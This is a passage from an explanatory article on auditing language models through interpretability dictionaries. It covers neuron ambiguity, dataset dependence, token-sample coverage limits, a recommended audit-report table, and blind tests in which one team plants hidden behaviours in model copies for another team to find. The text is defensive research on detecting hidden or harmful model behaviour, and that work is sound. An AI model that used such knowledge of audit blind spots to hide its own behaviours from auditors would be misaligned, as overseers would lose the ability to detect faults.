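If one neuron responds to many kinds of car, an auditor cannot tell from its activity alone which kind is present. The model may represent the difference through a combination of neurons, which the auditor would have to find. A list of neurons also leaves out the attention layers.

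testingthewaters (2026), in *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, objects that the results depend on the text the researchers used. The post suggests repeating the tests on prompts designed to bypass a model's safeguards, nonsense text, system prompts, new patterns that the model has to learn from the prompt, and "glitch tokens", which are known to cause strange behaviour. Safety problems are likely to involve unusual inputs like these.

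One result from Tigges and colleagues partly answers this objection. An AI model used the descriptions to write text that activated neurons more strongly than anything in a sample of 10 billion tokens. The descriptions therefore hold for some text outside the sample, but the result also shows that even 10 billion tokens did not cover the full range of the neurons' behaviour. The objection applies to dictionaries too, with the added problem that the training text determines which latents exist.

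### What an audit report should state

An auditor who uses a dictionary should report enough for readers to judge what it could have missed. Five items would cover most of this, and the table lists them for the largest dictionary of Claude 3 Sonnet. Templeton and colleagues provided the first four.

| Item | What it tells the reader | Claude 3 Sonnet |
|---|---|---|
| Token sample | How rare a latent can be before it looks dead | 10 million tokens |
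| Live latents | The most features that can have a latent of their own | About 11.7 million of 33.6 million |
| Frequency floor | How common a concept must be to have an even chance of a latent | Slightly less than once in 12 million tokens |
| Unexplained variance | How much of the activations the dictionary leaves out | Up to 35% |
| Recovery of planted features | How often the whole audit finds a known fault | None planted |

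The report should also name the layers the auditor examined, because the auditing game showed that a concept can be visible in one layer and missing from the descriptions of another.

The token sample should include the text used for the audit, with a description of its source. If a latent never fires on $N$ independently drawn tokens, its true frequency is below about $3/N$ with 95 per cent confidence. For 10 million tokens, the limit is about one in 3.3 million, so a latent that never fired in the sample could still fire 300,000 times while the model processes a trillion tokens. This limit holds only if the text the model processes after release resembles the sample.

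A frequency floor is more informative than an average over a list of concepts because it shows where coverage starts to fail. The auditor should also report how coverage changes above and below the floor. Low unexplained variance does not mean that few features are missing.

Planted features test the audit most directly, because they also show whether the auditor notices a latent that exists. One team could train copies of the model with hidden behaviours, and another could audit them without knowing what to look for. The dictionary's training text should not contain more examples of the planted behaviour than it would of a natural fault, or the test will make the audit look better than it is. The first team should plant features of varying frequency in several ways, since success in *AuditBench* depended heavily on how the behaviours were planted.

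The number of planted features limits how precise the result is. If an audit finds all 20 planted features of one kind, its true success rate for that kind could still be as low as 86 per cent, at 95 per cent confidence. If it finds none of the 20, the true rate could be as high as 14 per cent.

In the invented example at the start of this section, the auditor would find about 86 per cent of common harmful features and 7 per cent of rare ones, after allowing for latents the auditor overlooks. If the search found nothing, the auditor could honestly report that the model probably has no common harmful feature of the kinds they would recognize, but would also have to report that the search provides almost no evidence about rare ones.
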